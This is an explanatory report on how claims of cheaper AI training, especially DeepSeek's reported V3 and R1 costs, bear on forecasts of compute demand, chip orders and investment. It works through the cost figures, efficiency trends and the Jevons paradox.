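# How claims of cheaper AI training move compute demand expectations and investment

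## Compute, training costs and who pays for AI chips

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend more on computing than on anything else. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts chips and computing time at 54% to 62% of total spending at the leading developers for which a breakdown exists. Every so often a developer reports that it has trained a capable model for a small fraction of what others had spent. These reports affect other companies, which are building data centres and chip factories based on forecasts of how much computing AI will need. If the same model takes less computing, those forecasts may be too high, or they may be too low because cheaper models could find many more uses. Investors have faced this question several times since January 2025, when the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model.

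### Training and inference

Compute is the computation used to train and run AI models. Engineers measure it in arithmetic operations (single additions or multiplications) or in chip-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run). The chips are accelerators, processors built to do the huge numbers of parallel calculations that AI requires. The best-known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

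A developer that runs 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators for 100 days uses 2.4 million chip-hours, which would cost $4.8 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the numerical precision common in training. If the chips average 40% of that peak, the run performs roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The developer pays for training before anyone uses the model. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests, and the developer pays for each one. Developers measure and price usage in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one. Marco Taboga's *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million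 output tokens. At those prices, a 2,000-token question with a 500-token answer costs the customer 2.5 cents.

Training is therefore a fixed cost, while inference is a running cost that grows with every request. The $4.8 million training cost in the example adds $4.80 to each request if the model answers a million of them, and about half a cent if it answers a billion.

Developers spend heavily on both training and inference. Working from press reports, Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion in 2025 on compute for research and development, which includes experiments as well as the training of finished models, and $2.7 billion on inference. The Chinese developer Z.ai spent a much larger share on research and development, with $183 million going to it and $9 million to inference in the first half of 2025. Anthropic still spends more on research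 and development than on inference, even as its customer base has grown. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers.

Some developers give away open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Anyone who runs one avoids the original training cost but still needs accelerators for inference. Taboga points out that the price of using such a model cannot rise far above the cost of renting the chips, because any company that rents chips can offer the same model.

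### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A developer can make training cheaper by buying better chips or by using its existing chips more efficiently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) distinguishes hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys, from algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from each operation. Both improve every year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that hardware performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023.

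Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure because it has no listed price. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines it by comparing two methods. If the old method reaches a certain performance with compute *C*, and the new method reaches the same performance with *C*/*f*, then *f* is the gain. If a new method has a gain of 4, the developer in the example above can train the same model with 600,000 chip-hours, for $1.2 million. Or it can use all 2.4 million chip-hours to train a better model, one that would have needed 9.6 million chip-hours under the old method. Those 9.6 million chip-hours are the run's effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

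The choice between those two uses of the same gain recurs throughout the dispute about chip demand. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the gain both ways, as less compute for a given capability or more capability for a given amount of compute. The method itself does not determine which a developer will choose.

The gain can also change with the amount of compute, so Gundlach and colleagues write it as a function, *f*(*C*). When they compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM, the Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. These models were very small by commercial standards, and the larger gains the paper derives for big training runs are extrapolations. Still, the result is a reason to check the scale at which a saving was measured before applying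 it to every training budget.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, so a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. The Epoch AI essay's guess is closer to tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold.

### From the user to the chip factory

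The money for AI chips comes first from users, who pay developers by subscription or by the token. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), a review of the prospectus the company filed before going public. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute. Two quarters earlier, it took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, and its backers covered the difference.

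Anthropic rents most of that compute. Its own capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips in them, was just $482 million in the half-year. OpenAI rents too. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), both companies get their computing mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whereas Google and Meta own most of the machines they use. (A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability available at the time, and a frontier lab is a company that develops them.)

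Rental contracts complicate the division between fixed and running costs. Tully puts the total value of seven of Anthropic's infrastructure agreements at $630 billion and reports that the company cannot cancel 70% of them by value, even if it doesn't use the capacity. Downing puts the total for its chip contracts at $800 billion. After signing, a developer that adopts a cheaper method still owes the same amount, so it has spare capacity and a strong incentive to use it.

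The companies that rent out computing power for AI are the hyperscalers, which run very large data centres and include Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put their expected capital expenditure on AI at nearly $700 billion for 2026, part of it for leases, power contracts and upkeep. Epoch AI estimates the worldwide figure at nearly $1 trillion a year. The hyperscalers long paid for such projects with cash from their businesses, but their spending has been catching up with that cash, and a company that has to borrow for its data centres has more to lose if its forecast is wrong. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital expenditure at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

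Training frontier models accounts for only some of the demand for AI chips, so a cheaper way to train a language model directly affects only part of that demand. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, for research, training and inference combined. With xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the share is probably still less than half. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

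Hyperscalers spend most of their data-centre money on equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, and that servers account for 60% of the total cost of ownership. Nvidia is the largest supplier. By late 2025 it had sold about half of all AI chips and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei also design AI chips.

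Most of these companies don't own a chip factory. Designers work on a chip for a year or longer, then send the manufacturer files that specify its physical layout, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, by the think tank IAPS. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading accelerators other than Huawei's. TSMC buys its most complex machines from ASML, a Dutch company that has no competitor for them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that sits beside the processor. This memory has become the most expensive part, at 63% of component costs.

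Chip designers keep much of what their customers pay. Epoch AI estimates that the components of all the AI chips from four leading designers cost about $53 billion in 2025. Nvidia alone had revenue of $44 billion in the quarter that ended in April 2025, according to Taboga. The comparison is rough because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and other products that the component estimate leaves out. But it helps explain why investors watch Nvidia first when they reassess chip demand.

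Power companies receive a modest share of the money, though electricity can limit how fast a hyperscaler builds. One accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven, and a large site runs hundreds of thousands of them. Even if all $0.9 billion of annual operating costs in Epoch AI's example went to the power company, it would take four decades to match the initial outlay.

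| Link in the chain | Main companies | Shares on a stock exchange |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, MiniMax, Z.ai | Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai; xAI as part of SpaceX; OpenAI still private in late October 2026 |
| Hyperscalers | Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | All four |
| Chip designers | Nvidia, AMD, Huawei (also Google and Amazon) | All except Huawei |
| Chip factories | TSMC | Yes |
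| Memory makers | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | All three |
| Factory equipment | ASML | Yes |
| Power companies | Local utilities and generators | Many, though governments own others |

The developers are new to the stock market. MiniMax and Z.ai listed in January 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, followed in June and raised $75 billion, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's S-1*, puts OpenAI's offering in 2027. In January 2025, an investor who thought cheap training would help specialist AI developers could sell Nvidia shares within seconds but could not buy shares in those developers on an exchange.

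### Why news about later years moves a share price today

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's profits for as long as the company lasts, so its price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. Investors discount distant profits, because a dollar in ten years is worth less to them than a dollar now. But there are many distant years, and their combined profits usually make up most of the share's value.

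Suppose investors expect a chip designer to earn $10 a share every year indefinitely, and discount future profits at 10% a year. The share is worth $10 ÷ 0.10 = $100, of which the next two years' profits account for only about $17. If investors then hear news that leads them to expect 20% lower profits from the third year onwards, the share is worth about $83, even if no customer has cancelled an order and the forecasts for the next two years are unchanged. The price can fall that far as fast as people can trade. Nvidia's shares fell 17% between the close of trading on 24 January 2025 and the close on 27 January, after investors had taken in DeepSeek's reported costs.

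### One tenfold saving, two forecasts

Suppose a developer publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for a given model to a tenth, and everyone accepts that it works. One investor expects chip orders to fall by the same proportion, while another expects them to rise.

The investor who expects chip demand to fall assumes that the amount of AI work is fixed. Developers will train the models they had already planned and customers will send the same requests, so the work will need a tenth of the chips. According to Taboga, market commentators explained part of the reaction to DeepSeek in similar terms. If a developer could train and serve a frontier model for so little, they reasoned, the forecasts of chip demand and the spending plans built on them were too high.

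This forecast also requires the saving to apply to inference. If Anthropic's research and development compute had fallen by 90% in 2025 while its inference compute stayed the same, its compute bill would have dropped from $6.8 billion to about $3.1 billion, a cut of 54% rather than 90%. Chip orders could also fall below a tenth of their previous level, because they add to an existing stock of accelerators. If the world suddenly needed only a tenth of that stock, buyers could stop ordering altogether for a while. The forecast also assumes that the saving surprised investors. Those who had already expected steady gains in efficiency would have less to revise.

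The investor who expects more orders assumes that the amount of AI work will grow more than tenfold, since tenfold growth would only return total compute to its starting level. Some of the growth could come from developers who spend the same budgets on larger models, and some from customers who find uses for AI that had been too expensive. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when greater efficiency raises total use of a resource. Axios invoked it in April 2026, when the cost of compute was falling quickly but use was growing even faster, so total spending kept rising. That rise fits the investor's forecast, but it could also have had other causes, such as models becoming more capable. The forecast also depends on whether customers will pay for all the additional use and whether TSMC, the memory makers and the power companies can support it.

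The two investors may also be thinking about different years. New uses take time to develop, but a hyperscaler can postpone an order as soon as next month. Because a share price reflects expected profits in all future years, the investors could agree that orders will dip next year and still disagree about whether to buy Nvidia.

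## What a low training-cost figure counts, and how much of the saving was expected

The two investors in that example agreed on the size of the saving, but in January 2025 real investors had only a figure of about $6 million. DeepSeek had published it a month earlier for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. The headlines were about a later model, R1, which the company built by giving V3 a further stage of training.

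### The $5.576 million

DeepSeek (2024) calculated the training cost in V3's technical report by multiplying the hours its chips ran in each stage by an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
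| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, took 96% of the GPU hours. DeepSeek then trained V3 to handle inputs of up to 128,000 tokens instead of 4,000, and in post-training taught it to answer in ways people prefer. The company used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. Pre-training took 54 days.

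The $2 an hour is an assumed rent that DeepSeek probably did not pay, since it mostly runs its own data centres, according to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million.

The assumed rent matters most in comparisons with other models. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's GPU-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with similar or lower scores. Meta used 11 times as many hours. The gap looks far wider in dollars, because Taboga cites a Stanford AI Index estimate of $170 million for the Llama model, which is 30 times DeepSeek's figure. If that estimate is based on the same hours, it implies a rent of about $5.50 per hour. At DeepSeek's rate of $2, Meta's run would have cost $62 million.

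DeepSeek also said that its figure excluded earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The table doesn't list the training of the R1-series model whose output V3 learned from during post-training, a process called distillation. The 5,000 GPU-hours given for post-training can hardly cover that model's training as well.

DeepSeek gave no compute figure for R1 itself in January 2025. Taboga cites a later peer-reviewed account that put the compute cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage at about $294,000. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful approaches more likely. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that the training raised the score of a first version, R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 71.0% on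 the problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest.

The stage was cheap partly because the method was new. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that every company was still at the start of this kind of training, where spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. The method also needs a strong model to start from. Some researchers had tried similar methods two years earlier with much worse results, which Mercer and colleagues say are assumed to be due to weaker base models.

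The V3 and R1 figures add up to $5.87 million. A competitor that already had DeepSeek's methods, code, data and engineers might repeat the final runs for about that much. But DeepSeek first had to pay people to develop the methods. Patel and colleagues put its staff at about 150. At an assumed average of $100,000 each, their pay would come to $15 million a year, nearly three times the V3 figure.

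### Checking the GPU-hours

Some commentators doubted even this narrow figure. A rough calculation can test it, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so pre-training took about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

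The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training are 9.6 × 10⁹ GPU-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. According to Patel and colleagues, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower network links. Its rated speed is therefore about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and DeepSeek's chips ran at 34% of that. DeepSeek did most of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the rated speed is twice as high, so by that measure the chips ran at 17%. Neither percentage is high enough to cast doubt on the reported GPU-hours.

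*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas and gets nearly the same result, 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations and 2.5 million GPU-hours. Its cost estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes an hourly GPU rate a little over half of DeepSeek's.

The calculation relies on DeepSeek's own count of tokens. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot verify how much text it was trained on, as Amodei points out. Training on twice as much text in the same hours would have meant running the chips at 34% of their maximum 8-bit speed, which is possible, but ten times as much would have required them to exceed that maximum.

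Unreported training hours are harder to rule out. But if the run took ten times as long as reported, the chips worked at about 3% of their 16-bit speed, which would be odd for a team that devoted much of its technical report to using them efficiently.

### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving probably came from an architecture called mixture of experts. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced one large block of parameters with 257 smaller ones, called experts. One expert processes every token. A small routing component scores how well each of the other 256 suits the token and picks the best eight. Each token therefore uses only 5.5% of the model's parameters.

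Llama 3.1 405B is dense, so it uses 11 times as many parameters per token as V3, and it took 11 times as many GPU-hours to train. The two ratios match partly by coincidence, because GPU-hours also depend on the amount of training text and the precision of the arithmetic. But the match suggests that V3's sparse use of its parameters accounts for much of the difference in GPU-hours.

Experts on different chips have to exchange data. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, and moving tokens between them would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers and scheduled the transfers to run while the chips were doing other calculations. It also had to prevent the router from sending too many tokens to a few experts, which would have left other chips idle. After each training step, the software slightly lowered the selection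 scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones.

Mixture of experts reduces the arithmetic in training and inference, but not the memory needed to hold the model. All 671 billion parameters must stay in memory in case the router selects them. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, so anyone who serves V3 still needs multiple accelerators.

Low-precision arithmetic lowers training costs by making each operation faster. Developers commonly train with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of V3's large matrix multiplications, which in theory doubles their speed. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one very large value in a group leaves too little precision for the small ones. To preserve accuracy, DeepSeek rescaled the numbers in small groups, moved running totals into 32-bit registers at short intervals, and kept sensitive parts of the model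 at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the error stayed within 0.25% of that of models trained with 16-bit numbers.

The third technique, compressed attention memory, mainly saves money at inference. A language model refers back to all earlier tokens to produce each new one, and it stores numbers about each of them in a key-value cache to avoid recalculating. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. With standard attention, a model of V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. V3 stores a compressed version of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs from them. For an input of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this shrinks the cache from about 510 gigabytes to 9, a reduction of 98%. Patel and colleagues give a reduction of 93.3%. The percentage depends on which older design is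 used for comparison. With either figure, a server can handle many more conversations at once.

Specialists knew most of these ideas before January 2025. As Mercer and colleagues point out, Google used mixture of experts in its GShard translation system in 2020, and DeepSeek published its own variant in January 2024. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, already used compressed attention. DeepSeek described its 8-bit training as the first validation of the method on an extremely large model, but Patel and colleagues write that leading American developers had used 8-bit training for some time. Both claims could be true if the American developers hadn't published their results. Patel and colleagues still credited DeepSeek with innovations that other leading developers lacked, and expected Western companies to copy them almost immediately.

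### DeepSeek's total spending

Patel and colleagues argued that treating $6 million as the cost of V3 was like treating the cost of one part as the cost of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the less powerful H20. They estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating cost at $944 million.

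The server estimate is nearly 300 times the V3 figure, but it isn't the cost of V3 either. Servers last for years, and DeepSeek shared these with the Chinese hedge fund that created it, High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. A fleet of 50,000 chips provides 438 million chip-hours a year, and V3's officially reported training would have taken 0.6% of them. The rest was available for experiments, other models, customers' requests and High-Flyer's trading, but nobody outside the two companies knows how they divided it.

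The evidence for the 50,000 chips is weak. The number comes from SemiAnalysis's model of accelerator supply, and Patel and colleagues present it as a belief, without purchase records or accounts. They specify about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s and mention orders for many more H20s, so it is unclear how many of the remaining 30,000 had arrived. Amodei used the same total, but he attributed the mix of chips to SemiAnalysis and warned that the reports might be wrong, so his essay does not independently confirm the figure. He also corrected his earlier statement in interviews that all 50,000 were H100s.

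The purchase Patel and colleagues describe most specifically is High-Flyer's 2021 investment in 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, made before the export restrictions. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. Even that lower estimate is about 90 times the V3 figure.

The compute used for experiments matters as much to a forecast of chip demand as the compute used for the final run. If a developer uses most of its research compute on experiments, a tenfold saving on final runs alone would barely change how many chips it needs. But many of DeepSeek's techniques would make experiments cheaper too.

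### The trend before DeepSeek

Investors could have expected part of this saving, because researchers had published estimates of how fast training was getting cheaper well before V3 came out. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with the size of each model, the amount of text used to train it, and its accuracy at predicting standard collections of text. They fitted a formula of the form

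L = A / (N_eff)^α + B / (D_eff)^β,

where *L* is the prediction error and *A*, *B*, *α* and *β* are constants. *N*_eff is the number of parameters and *D*_eff the number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows at a steady rate every year to represent better methods. The growth rates that best fit the data show how much less compute a newer model needs to reach the same error. Ho and colleagues found that the requirement halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months.

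GPT-4 makes a convenient starting point. Taboga cites the AI Index's estimate that its training compute cost about $79 million. From August 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model, to V3's release in December 2024 is 28 months, or 3.5 halvings:

$79 million ÷ 2^3.5 ≈ $7 million.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million is only a little lower, but the confidence interval is wide. The same calculation gives $1.6 million if each halving takes five months and $20 million if it takes 14. V3 could therefore have cost anywhere from about a third of what the true trend implied to about three times as much.

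The calculation also leaves out better hardware. Epoch AI reports that performance per dollar rose by 49% a year from 2023 onwards. If it rose at that rate throughout the period, a dollar bought about 2.5 times as many operations at the end as at the start, and the expected cost falls to $2.8 million, half of what DeepSeek reported. But in DeepSeek's tests V3 was comparable to GPT-4o, a later and better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek could presumably have matched GPT-4 for less than $5.6 million.

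The starting figure is an outside estimate, and it may assume a different price per chip-hour from DeepSeek's, as the Llama estimate apparently does. Ho and colleagues also warn that their method is unreliable over short periods, and they could not separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training text. They measured text prediction after pre-training, so their rate excludes gains from post-training, which helped V3 on mathematics and coding tests.

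### Amodei's comparison with Claude

Amodei reached a similar conclusion by comparing V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's". He guessed that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also judged V3 somewhat worse than Sonnet, a gap he equated with another factor of two in training cost. Combined with a fourfold decline, that would put V3 on trend if it cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

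V3's $5.6 million would be an eighth of Sonnet's cost if Sonnet cost $45 million. If Anthropic spent less than $45 million, V3 was more expensive than the trend implied. Amodei wrote that V3 was "on-trend at best and probably not even that". With Ho and colleagues' slower rate, equivalent to 2.8-fold a year, the break-even cost for Sonnet falls to between $25 million and $32 million. Sonnet's stated cost of "a few $10M's" could be above or below that range.

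The argument depends heavily on Amodei's judgement. The fourfold rate and the factor of two are both his guesses, he did not publish Sonnet's exact cost, and he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. *Anthropic CEO*, a commentary on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, argues that the Sonnet that clearly beat V3 at coding was an updated version, not the original whose date Amodei used. If the updated version is the benchmark, less time passed between the two models, and the trend explains less of the saving.

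Amodei thought DeepSeek's V3 contained impressive engineering and should have attracted attention when it appeared in December. He saw the reduction in training costs as expected, but thought it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate it.

### Was there a steady trend?

Both calculations assume that methods improve at a fairly even pace. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this. They attribute 72% of the efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. They attribute most of the rest to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. On this account, progress consists of rare jumps separated by long periods of small refinements.

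Researchers had published both advances before August 2022. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the average rate of improvement since 2012 overstates what anyone should have expected between GPT-4 and V3, and DeepSeek's saving was more unusual than Amodei suggested.

Ho and colleagues attribute much less to the Transformer, about 20% of the gains over nine years. They also looked for a slowdown after 2018 and found, if anything, slightly faster progress, though they could not have detected modest changes with their data. Neither study is conclusive, because Ho and colleagues compared models that differed in many ways at once, and Gundlach and colleagues' figures for large models are extrapolations. Ho and colleagues were wary of extrapolation. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but they never observed a saving of even 10,000-fold.

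Investors who knew this research in December 2024 could have expected a model of GPT-4's quality to cost about $2 million to $20 million to train, a range that included DeepSeek's figure. The figure would have startled investors who based their idea of a frontier model's usual cost on the AI Index's figures of $170 million for Llama 3.1 405B or $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

### Training cost, posted price and cost per task

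The price of using R1 also attracted attention. According to Taboga, DeepSeek's posted price was $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. This 27-fold difference does not imply an equal difference in training cost, because the price of a token depends on the cost of running the model and on the profit or loss the seller accepts. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was selling at cost to gain customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a still cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1.

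Prices for a given level of performance have continued to fall. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching particular scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

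The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that sellers can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall in price comes from shrinking profit margins and not from using less compute.

Estimates of how fast costs fall depend heavily on the method. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks* fits a line to the same results from one coding benchmark in three ways. The cost of reaching a given score halves every 2.43 months with one method and every 1.03 months with another, which amounts to a 31-fold or a 3,200-fold decline over a year.

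Customers' bills do not necessarily fall at any of these rates. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and found that the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for the quality of the models on sale, prices roughly halved each year. That is far slower than Roodman and Bye's 13-fold rate, probably in part because they followed the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market. The adjusted rate is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Removing those whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the rate by two-thirds of its original size, though it hardly altered the ranking of models.

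Zhu also found that the cost of completing a task had stopped falling. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and the number of tokens they use rose faster than the price of a token fell. For example, output tokens from Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, cost half as much as those from GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model on a standard set of tests. By Taboga's figures, running the whole set cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

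| What is getting cheaper | Estimated decline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for a given accuracy at predicting text, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold a year | Ho and colleagues |
| Customer's cost of reaching a given benchmark score | 13-fold a year | Roodman and Bye |
| Posted price, adjusted for quality, 2025–2026 | About 2-fold a year | Zhu |
| Posted price of an unchanged model, 2025–2026 | About 10% a year | Zhu |
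| Customer's cost per completed task | No longer falling | Zhu |

The 13-fold rate measures customers' costs, so it is a poor guide for an investor forecasting training budgets. It is also a poor guide to inference demand. If a model needs a tenth of the compute for each token but writes ten times as many tokens to finish a task, the task takes the same amount of compute.

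## When efficiency raises total use of a resource and when it lowers it

If better methods cut the compute needed for each task, total compute use depends on how many more tasks people then run. Victorian Britain had a similar debate about coal. Many writers feared a shortage and expected more efficient engines and furnaces to make up for it. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that greater efficiency would increase coal use. He called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using fuel economically meant using less of it.

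### Jevons's argument about coal

Jevons pointed out that an industry's coal use is the number of its works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. A better blast furnace lowers that average. But it also makes ironmaking more profitable, which attracts new capital. As more furnaces open, the price of pig iron falls and customers buy more of it, until the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improved design saves. Where a trade's own coal use did not rise in this way, Jevons expected its growth to stimulate other trades that also burned coal.

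Jevons's main evidence was the steam engine. Engineers rated an engine by its duty, the weight of water it could raise one foot on a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. His table starts at 5.6 million pounds in 1769 and reaches 80 million in 1850, a 14-fold improvement. By then Britain used steam to drain its mines and towns, pump water to high ground and drive its factories.

Early steam engines show why buyers could respond so strongly. Thomas Savery's design wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so in Jevons's words "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Later engineers made steam cheaper than horses or wind for one job after another. Jevons expected further fuel savings to give steam ploughs and steamships the advantage over horses and sails.

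Jevons applied his argument to industry, where cheaper power lowers the price of something that other people buy. He did not extend it to households, which burned about a third of the coal. If they economised, he thought, most of the coal they saved would be left for later generations.

*The Coal Question* reports that after Scottish ironworks began preheating the air blown into their furnaces, they used less than a third as much coal per ton of iron, but their total coal consumption rose tenfold. Their output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold.

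### The price elasticity of demand

Jevons wrote decades before economists had a standard measure of how strongly buyers respond to price. That measure, the price elasticity of demand, is the percentage rise in the quantity bought for each 1% fall in price. If a 1% price cut leads customers to buy 1.5% more, the elasticity is 1.5.

Let *A* be the efficiency of an AI system, meaning the amount of useful service that one unit of compute provides, and let *w* be the price of that unit. If sellers charge only what the compute costs them, a unit of service costs *w*/*A*. With a constant elasticity *ε*, customers buy

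S = k × (w/A)^(−ε),

where *k* stands for everything else that affects demand, such as incomes and the quality of the models. Each unit of service takes 1/*A* units of compute, so total compute use is

C = S/A = k × w^(−ε) × A^(ε−1).

If *k* and *w* stay the same, compute use is proportional to A^(ε−1). The *ε* in the exponent comes from customers buying more of the service, and the −1 from each unit of service needing less compute. Compute use therefore rises with efficiency if the elasticity *ε* is above 1 and falls if *ε* is below 1.

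Take the tenfold saving that divided the two investors. The service now costs a tenth as much, and the outcome depends on the elasticity:

| Price elasticity | Use of the service | Compute use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 3.2 | × 0.32 | 24% |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | × 32 | × 3.2 | 340% |

The last column gives the rebound effect, the part of the expected saving that is lost because cheaper use leads to more use. A customer who runs 100 chips before the improvement might expect to need 10 afterwards, a saving of 90. With an elasticity of 0.5, the customer needs 32 chips, so extra use cancels 22 of the 90, a partial rebound of 24%. The Jevons paradox requires a rebound above 100%, as in the bottom row, where the customer ends up needing 316 chips. For small efficiency gains, the rebound is the elasticity expressed as a percentage.

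Economists returned to Jevons in the 1970s, when governments had begun to require more efficient cars after the oil crisis and people wondered how much fuel the rules would save, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts. UC Irvine's *If efficiency hasn't cut energy use, then what?* (2010) reports the economist Ken Small's finding that additional driving cancelled no more than 20% of the petrol saved by better engines, and much less in the short term. That corresponds to an elasticity of 0.2 at most. A better engine reduces the money a driver spends on petrol but not the time a trip takes, which limits how much more people drive.

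### Profits, other costs and delay

The formula assumes that customers receive the whole saving. A seller without close competitors may keep some of it as profit. Suppose a tenfold gain in efficiency lowers the price by a factor of only 3.2. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers then buy 5.6 times as much, and compute use falls to 56% of its old level instead of tripling. If sellers always kept this proportion of their savings, the elasticity would have to exceed 2 before efficiency raised compute use.

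In Jevons's account, competition prevents sellers from keeping the saving as profit, because high profits attract new furnaces and the price of iron falls. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI developers charge a premium for new capabilities until others catch up, which implies that prices fall in the same way, but later. Sellers can also spend their extra profit on more compute, in which case the saving raises demand even if customers never get lower prices.

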